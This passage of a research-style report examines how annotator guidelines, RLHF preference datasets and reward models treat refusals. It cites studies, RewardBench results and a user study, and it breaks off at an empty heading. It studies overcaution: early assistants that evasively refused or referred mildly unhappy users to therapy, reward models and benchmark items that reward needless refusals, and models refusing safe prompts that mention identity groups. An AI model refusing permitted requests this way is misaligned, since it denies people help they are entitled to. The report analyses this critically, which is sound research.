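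When crowdworkers compared the new models with older ones, Bai and colleagues told them "to prefer less evasive responses when both responses were equally harmless". This instruction only breaks ties, so an evasive refusal still beats an answer that the crowdworker considers more harmful.

According to Bai and colleagues, the new tie-break instruction narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between two models. One was a helpful-only model, and the other was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Anthropic had collected under separate instructions. Bai and colleagues calculated the scores from the crowdworkers' choices using Elo, a rating system used in chess, in which only the difference between two scores matters.

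An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one model always gives an evasive refusal. Another gives a harmful response to 40% of prompts and a harmless, more engaged one to the other 60%. The evasive model's lead in Elo points is

lead = 400 × log₁₀(share won / share lost)

If crowdworkers split evenly when both responses are harmless, the evasive model wins 40% + 30% = 70% of comparisons and leads by 147 points. If they always follow the tie-break, it wins only 40% and trails by 70 points. Neither model's responses change between the two cases, but under the tie-break the model that never does harm gets the lower harmlessness score. Scores collected under this instruction therefore partly measure how a model refuses, and aren't comparable with scores collected under the old instruction.

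The tie-break's actual effect is harder to determine. Measuring it directly would require two groups of crowdworkers to rank the same responses, one group with the tie-break and one without.

Bai and colleagues used the tie-break in the human evaluation but not in the labels that trained the new assistant, for which an AI judge replaced human judges of harmlessness. They also built the same preference into a test for AI judges and reward models, adding 217 harder comparisons to an existing set of 221. In some of the new comparisons, an evasive response should lose to one that is both harmless and helpful.

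Wang and colleagues instead let their annotators select "Neither response is valid" for serious failures, in which neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. Two refusals of the same request seem to qualify, though an annotator might decide that a polite, well-explained refusal isn't a serious failure. Wang and colleagues excluded these labels from the dataset, so it probably contains few pairs of refusals. A reward model trained on it therefore has little chance to learn whether a refusal with an explanation is better than "I can't help with that".

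### Scales and disagreement

None of the four comparison guidelines below has a separate category for refusals.

| Guidelines | Scale | Rule on harm | If both responses refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | Ranking, plus a 1–7 quality rating for each response | Harmlessness usually outweighs helpfulness | Rank by the general criteria |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness evaluation | Choice between two responses | The less harmful response wins | The less evasive one wins if they are equally harmless |
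| Wang and colleagues | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better", with no tie | None | Probably "Neither response is valid" |
| Lambert | 1–8, with no tie | None | Choose the more useful one, using 4 or 5 for a near-tie |

Ouyang and colleagues also had annotators answer yes/no questions about each response, but none was about whether the response refused. Annotators would most naturally mark a refusal as failing to follow the instruction, a label that also covers responses that misunderstood the task. They might also mark an explained refusal as expressing a moral judgment. A researcher could not identify the refusals later from either answer.

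The strength of a preference can matter as much as its direction. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues used, annotators should mark a response as "much better" if it follows all the instructions and the other doesn't. They would normally give an answer this rating over a refusal, but if one good answer is just a little clearer than another, they should mark it only "slightly better".

Most developers discard that difference before training, but Wang and colleagues tested a loss function that keeps it:

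loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the reward model starts with equal scores for both responses, a slight preference produces a loss of 0.69 and a strong one produces 2.08. Each refusal that loses to a full answer therefore affects the model three times as much as a minor difference in wording. Correct safety refusals would have the same effect in the opposite direction if guidelines told annotators to mark them as much better than dangerous answers.

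Wang and colleagues also removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed. They had three to five people judge each one, kept the three most similar verdicts, and dropped the comparison if those verdicts were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of comparisons. They also dropped the 22% in which the average verdict rounded to zero.

If two annotators rate an answer much better than a refusal and a third rates the refusal much better, their scores are 3, 3 and −3. That is a spread of six points, so the filter removes the comparison. Filtering raised agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, but it also tends to remove the refusals that people disagree about most. A reward model trained on the remaining data has to extrapolate to those cases from easier ones.

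To limit costs, most comparisons in InstructGPT's data were each labelled by only one annotator, so a refusal that other annotators might have judged differently stayed in the data with that one person's label.

### One request under three guidelines

Suppose a user writes, "How can I read my daughter's text messages without her knowing?" The daughter could be six or twenty-six. An annotator has three responses to rank:

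- **Answer:** "Install a monitoring app on her phone and hide its icon."
- **Flat refusal:** "I can't help with that."
- **Redirection:** "I can't help you read her messages in secret, but I can explain parental controls that she would know about."

The annotator considers the answer much more helpful than either refusal, and the redirection more helpful than the flat refusal. Both refusals seem equally harmless. How much more harmful the annotator finds the answer depends largely on how old they imagine the daughter to be.

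| Extra harm in the answer | HelpSteer2-Preference | InstructGPT, final evaluation | Constitutional AI, harmlessness evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer first, refusals unranked | Answer, redirection, flat refusal | Answer, redirection, flat refusal |
| Slight | Answer first, refusals unranked | Answer, redirection, flat refusal | Redirection, flat refusal, answer |
| Serious | Answer first, refusals unranked | Redirection, flat refusal, answer | Redirection, flat refusal, answer |

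Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, the ranking is the same in every row because harm isn't a criterion. The answer is "much better" than either refusal because it follows the instruction. An annotator comparing the two refusals would probably mark "Neither response is valid", which produces no training pair. But an annotator who counted the redirection as a partial attempt could rank it above the flat refusal.

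In InstructGPT's final evaluation, the middle row falls under the exception. The answer ranks first because it is much more helpful than the refusals and only slightly more harmful, and the request doesn't clearly belong to a high-stakes area. If the annotator sees serious harm, the exception no longer applies and both refusals rank above the answer. The redirection always ranks above the flat refusal because it is equally harmless and more helpful.

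Under Constitutional AI's instruction, an annotator who sees even slight extra harm in the answer must rank it below both refusals. If the annotator sees none, all three responses are equally harmless, and the answer wins because it is the least evasive.

The middle row shows the effect of the guidelines most clearly. The same annotator, with the same opinion of the responses, ranks the answer above the flat refusal under two sets of guidelines and below it under the third. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to penalize refusals in the first two cases and reward them in the third.

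Only HelpSteer2's guidelines were used to produce training labels; the other two were used for evaluations. InstructGPT's annotators prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, and that priority would rank the answer first in every row.

### What companies keep private

Developers now publish more about how they want their models to behave than about how annotators should rank responses. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, describes OpenAI's detailed specification and the constitution of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Such documents describe good behaviour, but annotators often have to choose between two flawed responses, and a description of the ideal response doesn't settle whether, for example, a needless refusal is worse than a slightly harmful answer. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also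 says that the public text may not include every detail.

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies and their data suppliers agree on detailed instructions with many special cases, and standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data it buys. He names HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent human preference datasets that developers have publicly released for models.

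Written guidelines may also be incomplete or out of date. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs during the project and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. In *Writing great instructions*, Mercor, a company that supplies annotators, describes spreadsheets that record rulings on unclear cases and warns against leaving them scattered through a Slack channel. A ruling on how to rank a particular kind of refusal could easily exist only in a chat message.

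It is therefore unclear whether annotators at the leading companies must now rank an explained refusal above a flat one, how they should treat partial compliance, or what they do when both responses refuse. Lambert notes that the companies don't disclose what share of their preference data comes from people rather than AI, so it is also unclear how much influence the annotators' labels have.

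## What changes when helpfulness and harmlessness are labelled separately?

A refusal can lose a helpfulness comparison but win a harmlessness comparison. Anthropic collected the two kinds of label separately for an early assistant in 2022, and reward models trained on one kind predicted the other less accurately than chance. Training on both kinds fixed this problem, but many early assistants trained this way gave evasive responses to anything remotely sensitive.

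### How Anthropic collected the labels

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two responses at each turn. For helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-only task, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately tried to provoke a harmful response, such as help planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* one.

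A reward model has to learn which response is better, so the response that the crowdworker picked as more harmful becomes the rejected one and the other becomes the chosen one. Suppose a crowdworker asks how to get into a neighbour's shed unnoticed. One response suggests taking the door off its hinges while the neighbour is at work, and the other is "Sorry, what do you mean?" When the crowdworker picks the advice about hinges as more harmful, the confused reply enters the dataset as the chosen response, although nobody judged it to be good.

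The conversation continues from the response the crowdworker picked, so helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on, while red-teaming conversations tend to get worse. In the shed example, the next turn follows the advice about hinges, so the conversation contains no example of how an assistant should handle a user who argues with a refusal.

Bai and colleagues chose this design so that crowdworkers could fully explore the model's weaknesses. In early versions of the task, crowdworkers chose the less harmful response, but some found it confusing to reward good behaviour while trying to provoke bad behaviour, and made errors.

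Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected the workers for writing quality, without checking whether the workers agreed with one another. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

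| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Helpfulness comparisons make up 73% of the total. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the initial model, so crowdworkers in that task rarely saw responses from the later, better models.

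### Why each kind of label predicts the other badly

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. They then measured how often each model gave the chosen response the higher score on comparisons held back from training. Models trained only on helpfulness data scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing when tested on harmlessness data, and vice versa. Bai and colleagues plot the exact accuracies and describe them as "significantly worse than chance".

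A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to red-teaming would score about 50%, so a score well below that indicates a systematic error. The error probably arises because the response that engages more with a harmful request is often both more useful to the user and more dangerous. A reward model trained on helpfulness data learns to prefer that response, but the harmlessness label marks it as rejected.

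Let p be the share of red-teaming comparisons in which a helpfulness-trained model prefers the more engaged response, and q the share in which the harmlessness label goes against that response. If the two are independent,

accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = ½ − 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

With invented values of p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, accuracy is 38%. It falls below 50% whenever p and q are both above one half. Conversely, a reward model trained only on harmlessness data may learn to prefer less engaged responses, and would then rank "I can't answer that" above a good recipe.

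The result is strong evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict, but it is indirect because the crowdworkers never labelled the same pair of responses for both. It also isn't specific to refusals, since a model trained on helpfulness labels makes the same error on the shed comparison whether it gives a low score to "Sorry, what do you mean?" or to a principled refusal.

Reward models trained on a mixture learned to do well on both kinds of comparison, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and giving the harmlessness comparisons extra weight:

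total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion).

They suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the prompt by type and then score the response accordingly. The two sets of prompts are easy to tell apart. In a separate experiment, they used a language model's internal activations to measure how far a prompt lay from the helpfulness data. At best, a random red-teaming prompt was measured as farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, without using any red-teaming prompts as examples. With ten examples of harmful prompts, the figure rose to 94%.

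If reward models do work this way, over-refusal is an obvious risk. A reward model that misclassified a harmless but sensitive question as red-teaming would score the responses on their harmlessness, so a refusal would get a high score.

### The evasive assistants

Earlier in the project, many of the assistants that Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This is the main early case of training that rewarded refusals and other evasive responses too much.

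Bai and colleagues think that training pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. On a red-teaming prompt, "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score, so the assistant only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. Being helpful takes much more skill. The reward model's scores on held-out prompts support this explanation. During training, scores for responses to red-teaming prompts reached the upper end of the range in the harmlessness data, while scores for responses to helpfulness prompts stayed well within the range in the helpfulness data and probably had room to improve.

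More harmlessness data of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, because if refusing is the least harmful response, a model can easily learn to refuse, and it is hard to improve on that. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But their crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at every turn. Beyond the first turn, the assistant could learn from the data what to avoid, but there were no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request.

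Bai and colleagues don't give the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data used to train the evasive assistants. The comparisons from the initial model were split almost evenly between the two, so if those assistants learned mostly from these comparisons, harmlessness data made up more of their training data than the 27% it makes up in the full dataset. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which requires no new labels. For future data, they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst.

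This explanation is plausible, but it accounts for refusals of harmful requests better than for sending a mildly unhappy user to therapy, since that user hasn't asked for anything harmful. For the evasiveness to extend to such users, either the reward model or the assistant probably had to treat sensitive prompts as though they were red-teaming. It is also unclear how much of the evasiveness came from the labelling instruction and how much from the mix of prompts. Separating the two would require a second dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the better response.

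The KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from its starting point, would have done little to prevent this drift towards refusals. Bai and colleagues multiplied the divergence from the starting model by 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. If the evasive assistants were trained with a similar setup, even a slight score advantage for refusals could have outweighed the penalty.

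The later assistants still avoided some harmless questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, one replied that it had no opinion on subjective matters like beauty. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no personal opinion, then explained that same-sex marriage was legal in every US state. Bai and colleagues picked these questions to illustrate that the assistant sometimes avoided sensitive subjects, so the examples don't show how often it did. The responses are typical, though, because the researchers generated 17 for each question and published the one their reward model ranked in the middle. In their experience, adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce anything from an extremely avoidant assistant to one that almost always engaged.

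Mixing the data did achieve its main purpose. *Constitutional AI* describes the mixed model from this earlier work as significantly more harmless than the helpful-only one. The mixed model also seems to have remained useful. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of professional writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpful-only model. However, few of the writers' prompts were adversarial, and the result didn't match the crowdworkers' other rankings. Later projects, including Meta's Llama 2 and Safe RLHF, kept separate scores for helpfulness and safety during training.

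### What won the harmlessness comparisons

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmlessness data, a random tenth of the total, and found that few were polite refusals.

| Category | Share | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice |
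| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produces nonsense, repeats the question, asks for more information, or doesn't know how to respond |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Does what the user wanted, or expresses harmful opinions |

So at most about one in eight chosen responses was a safety refusal. Some of the unhelpful responses, in which the model failed to work out a response, may count as abstentions, but many were just failures. The harmlessness data therefore rewards many ways of not answering and gives a reward model few good refusals to learn from.

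*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reproduces a pair in which the chosen response is harmful. The user wants pranks to play on "a nerd at school". The chosen response suggests tricking someone gullible into handing over a wallet or phone, while the rejected response suggests filling the victim's locker with dog mess. If this pair comes from the red-teaming task, as the request suggests, the crowdworker judged the locker prank more harmful, so the advice to steal became the chosen response.

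The red-teaming prompts vary just as much. Some concern violent crime, but Chehbouni and colleagues also found one in which the user asks what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Comparing the harmfulness of replies to such a prompt teaches a reward model little about safety, and could teach it to reward an empty reply to a harmless question.

The audit has two limits. Only one person, a member of the research team, categorised each conversation. More importantly, the researchers looked only at chosen responses, so the audit can't show whether the data favours or penalises good refusals. With 11.8% of chosen responses acceptable, the data would favour good refusals if 5% of rejected responses were acceptable, but penalise them if 20% were.

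### What models learn from each part

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained models on the data and counted refusals. They chose three older base models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) without extensive safety training, so that any caution would come from the new data. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

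All nine models were tested on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose over-refusal. It contains unsafe requests and safe ones that a cautious model might mistake for unsafe.

| Base model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
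| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from almost zero to between 44% and 63%, and for safe prompts to between 16% and 34%. The models partly distinguished the two, refusing unsafe prompts 27 to 37 points more often, but they also refused many requests they should have answered.

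The helpfulness-only models refuse at near-zero rates, which shows that training on this data doesn't teach refusal. The base models probably seldom refused either, so the low rates don't show that the training discourages refusal. Evidence that refusals are penalized has to come from the cross-test of reward models.

Some of the increase in refusals after adding harmlessness data may come from imitation rather than direct preference optimization, because Chehbouni and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can't reliably separate a safety refusal from a confused reply. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the responses from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. Some of the responses containing "sorry" said that the model didn't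 understand the question, as one would expect if it had learned from chosen responses like "Sorry, what do you mean?"

The two parts of the dataset also cover different subjects. Cooking, history and holidays are common in the helpfulness data, while the harmlessness data contains more slurs and talk of crime. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. A model could therefore learn to refuse prompts that contain certain words, whatever the user wants.

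Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each of 50 identity terms into them. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals of these safe prompts for nearly all groups. But on the main test, it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, by 12 points for GPT-2, compared with 11 points for safe prompts. Some of the improvement may come from the models refusing less overall, perhaps because the filter removed some of the data used to train them to refuse. Pythia refused safe prompts slightly more often after filtering.

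Researchers disagree about whether separate labels make this trade-off unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed 100 influential papers that cite the Anthropic work and found that about half mention its trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, treating it as an unavoidable result of making models safe. They argue that much of the trade-off comes from poor data and oversimplified goals. Both views are partly right. When a user asks how to kill someone, the two goals conflict however well annotators label the responses. But refusing a safe question because it mentions African Americans serves neither goal, and better data could reduce such errors.

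### Equal refusal rates in the pooled data

Oprea and Bâra reach a very different result about refusals in the same dataset. They report that about 72–73% of chosen responses are refusals, and almost the same share of rejected ones. They conclude that refusing has little effect on which response people prefer.

They used the public version of Anthropic's data, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing, and didn't separate the helpfulness comparisons from the harmlessness ones. They name the software behind their toxicity and similarity scores, but not the method they used to detect refusals.

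A rate of 72% is hard to believe. Harmlessness comparisons make up about 27% of the data, so even if every chosen response there were a refusal, more than 60% of the chosen responses in the helpfulness part would also have to be refusals. Yet the models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the helpfulness part refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts and 0.1% of safe ones.

One possible explanation is that the detector searched whole conversations instead of final responses. Oprea and Bâra describe extracting the final response before training their reward models, but the samples they print under "chosen" and "rejected" are entire conversations, and the average length they report, about 950 characters, also seems more typical of a conversation than a single reply. The two versions of a conversation are identical until the last response, so a phrase such as "I can't" in an earlier response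 would make the detector count both as refusals.

Counting refusal phrases anywhere in a conversation could hide a large difference between chosen and rejected final responses. Suppose 70% of conversations contain such a phrase before the final response, and in the remaining 30%, 10% of the chosen final responses are refusals, compared with 5% of the rejected ones. The totals would be 73% for chosen conversations and 71.5% for rejected ones, although refusals were twice as common among the chosen final responses in that remaining 30%.

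A phrase detector can also misread the final response. In the rejected response of the school prank example, the assistant first says it can't do this exactly, then suggests the locker prank anyway.

Even with a perfect detector, pooling the two parts could make opposite effects cancel out. The rates in this example are invented:

| Part of the data | Share of all pairs | Refusals among chosen responses | Refusals among rejected responses |
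|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 2% | 6% |
| Harmlessness | 27% | 30% | 19% |
| Both together | 100% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

Suppose no pair contains two refusals. In the helpfulness part, refusals win one in four comparisons with other responses, which puts them ln(6/2), or about 1.10, below those responses in Bradley–Terry units. In the harmlessness part, refusals score ln(30/19), or about 0.46, above other responses. Across the whole dataset, the gap is very close to zero. A reward model could still learn both effects, because its input includes the prompt as well as the response.

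Oprea and Bâra also tested whether adding a refusal indicator improves a reward model's predictions. Their best text-only model ranked the chosen response higher in 72% of pairs. The refusal indicator raised this to 74%, and a toxicity score raised it to 78%. Their scoring formula allows the effect of a refusal to depend on the rest of the text, so the small gain is compatible with refusals helping in some conversations and hurting in others. The indicator could also just be picking up something else about the conversation.

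A better test would count only refusals in the final responses and compare, across the parts of the dataset, how often they are preferred to responses that don't refuse. Neither the totals from Oprea and Bâra nor the categories from Chehbouni and colleagues provide that figure.

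## Do reward models and AI judges mark refusals down?

Many reward models don't mark refusals down. In public tests, the strongest ones nearly always score a refusal above a harmful answer, and some of them also score an answer above a needless refusal. Others give refusals, or answers, the higher score almost regardless of the request. AI judges mark safety refusals down on average, but by less than Arena voters do.

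### Paired tests in RewardBench

A fair test is to give a reward model a refusal and an answer to the same prompt and see which scores higher. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, which runs this test on 740 safety prompts. Each prompt has one response labelled better and one labelled worse, and the reward model passes if it scores the better one higher, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time.

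The refusal should win on 490 of the prompts, which comprise requests for dangerous or offensive content, the unsafe XSTest prompts, and prompts from Do-Not-Answer. The other 250 are the safe XSTest prompts, where the answer should win.

Lambert and colleagues picked out models that show three patterns. The figures are the percentage of pairs that each model got right.

| Model | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, unsafe | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, safe |
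|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate the two** | | | | | |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 61.8 | 93.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 |
| **Favour refusing** | | | | | |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 |
| **Favour answering** | | | | | |
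| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | 39.0 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 90.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 37.5 | 94.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 |

UltraRM scored the dangerous response above the refusal in 82 of 100 pairs. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat made the opposite mistake and scored the refusal higher on 58% of the safe prompts. A single safety score can hide such differences. Because two-thirds of the prompts call for a refusal, a model that always preferred the refusal would be right on 66% of all prompts, while one that always preferred the answer would be right on 34%.

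Both of the models that favour refusing are chat assistants trained with direct preference optimization, so they have no separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues scored their responses with a formula that follows from that method:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the trained model and π_ref is the model it started from. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared. Qwen's result means that training usually raised the probability of the needless refusal by a larger factor than that of the answer. The finished assistant doesn't necessarily refuse 58% of such prompts, since the refusal may have been very unlikely to begin with.

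Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models and chose these eight as examples, so the table doesn't show how common each pattern was. All eight are also old. Their results show that reward models from 2024 scored refusals very differently, so any general claim about a refusal penalty in that year's models is doubtful.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Each of its 450 safety prompts has four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing would score 25%. The 21 top-ranked models overall still score between 88.1% and 96.9% on safety. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader, scores 96.7%. The general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic used as AI judges score slightly lower, at 88.1–90.9%.

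These scores are good evidence that leading reward models don't mark down refusals of harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about how they score needless refusals. Malik and colleagues say the safety set tests whether models correctly comply as well as whether they correctly refuse. But they also say they built each item from one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. Since only one response per item is right, it should be the noncompliant one, and a reward model that always favoured refusing would score very well. The 250 safe prompts in the original RewardBench are a better check for that bias.

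A few of the labels are also doubtful. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find suspect items, and flags six of the 450 in the safety set. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response labelled as right refuses on copyright grounds, and the highest-scoring "wrong" response sketches some fan fiction. According to the audit, the fan fiction is the better response. Six items can't change a model's score by much, but this one rewards the over-refusal that developers try to remove.

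To discourage needless refusals, some researchers combine a leading reward model with another AI judge. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score from Skywork's reward model with one from GPT-5-mini, prompted to look for refusals.

### How people rate five forms of response

RewardBench mostly compares a refusal with an answer and treats all refusals alike. Zheng and colleagues tested how people, and then reward models, judged the five forms of response described at the start of this report, from direct refusal to full compliance.

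The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, one for each of four areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, a participant saw two requests and was given a benign motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. One request was "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" The benign motive was to protect an employer's network, and the malicious one was to learn about common defences to get past them. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance.

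Half the participants saw full compliance with the benign requests and one of the other four forms in reply to each malicious one. The rest saw the reverse. Everyone saw each of those four forms once and full compliance four times, so each person made eight judgments, for a total of 3,840.

The table shows how much each form's ratings differed from those for full compliance. Ratings were on seven-point scales, so the largest possible difference is six.

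| Form | Helpful | Satisfied | Would use again | Transparent | Ethically appropriate | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

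Every form of refusal was rated worse than full compliance on every measure. Partial compliance lowered ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal on every positive measure. Adding an explanation helped most with transparency, where it cut the loss from a direct refusal by more than half, but it helped much less with helpfulness. People even rated the refusals as less ethically appropriate than compliance.

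Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance based on these results, but there are reasons to be careful. Partial compliance means giving a deliberately vague answer without telling the user that anything was left out, yet participants rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. They may not have noticed what was missing. They also didn't need the information, and someone who tried to use a vague answer might find it more annoying than an honest refusal.

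The study also provides little evidence about truly dangerous requests, because its requests were neutral and the researchers checked that no response contained harmful content. When a user had a malicious motive, full compliance could mean explaining how vaccines work to someone who planned to write a misleading speech. People might feel differently about an assistant that gave instructions for a weapon.

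### Does a malicious motive change the ratings?

Zheng and colleagues' coefficients don't support their conclusion that participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a benign one.

The conclusion rests on a regression with terms for the form of the response, the motive, each combination of the two, and whether the response suited the motive. In this experiment, the other terms already determine the last one, because full compliance always counts as a match for a benign motive and a mismatch for a malicious one, and anything short of full compliance counts the opposite way. The regression therefore can't separate their effects, and the coefficient for a combination such as "direct refusal with a malicious motive" has no clear meaning by itself. Only the sum of all the terms that apply to a group can be interpreted.

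For a direct refusal, the sums for satisfaction are:

- benign motive: −3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94
- malicious motive: −3.14 − 0.61 + 0.80 = −2.95

The 0.80 is the penalty for a mismatch. It applies to the refusal when the motive is benign, and to the full compliance that the refusal is compared with when the motive is malicious. The two sums average −3.45, which matches the table above and confirms this reading.

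A direct refusal lowered ratings by about one point less when the motive was malicious. For partial compliance, the figures are −1.56 and −1.25. Participants seem to have made some allowance for refusals of requests they knew were malicious, though far from a full one. This result fits the Arena data, in which safety refusals lost less often on flagged prompts, and it avoids the problem that the competing model might also have refused. It still depends on how seriously participants took their roles, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't verify that those assigned a malicious motive answered from that point of view.

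### How reward models rank the same five forms

In the second half of the study, Zheng and colleagues used five reward models that had done well on RewardBench (two from Skywork, two from the QRM series and one from the Tulu project). They also used GPT-4o as an AI judge, which rated responses from −3 to 3. All six models scored the five forms of response with no motive stated, with a benign motive and with a malicious one.

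The requests came from two sets. One contained 45 harmless-looking requests, including those from the user study. The other contained 440 requests from CASE-Bench, which look harmful but can be harmless in the right context.

When the harmless-looking requests included a stated malicious motive, most reward models switched from scoring full and partial compliance higher to scoring direct and explained refusals higher. Their scores for refusals therefore depended on the user's stated motive as well as the form of the refusal.

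The reward models' rankings differed more on the requests that looked harmful. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and the Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while the others placed it lower. When the motive was malicious, several models ranked the direct refusal first. Two reward models that both rank well on a public leaderboard could therefore give a developer opposite training signals for the same response.

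Partial compliance often came last among the four forms of response other than full compliance. Zheng and colleagues say this held across all conditions, but they also say models favoured full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. The result seems most reliable for malicious motives, where the statements are consistent.

They describe the rankings as a conflict with what users prefer. Some conflict is intended when the motive is malicious, because the participants were playing someone who wanted to misuse the information, and a developer has no reason to train a reward model to please that person. The scores for partial compliance are harder to explain. People rated it far higher than direct refusal, but many of the reward models scored it lower, even though both withhold the actionable detail. A lower score might be justified for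 a reward model trained on harmlessness labels if even general information gives some help to a person with bad intentions.

### AI judges and Arena voters

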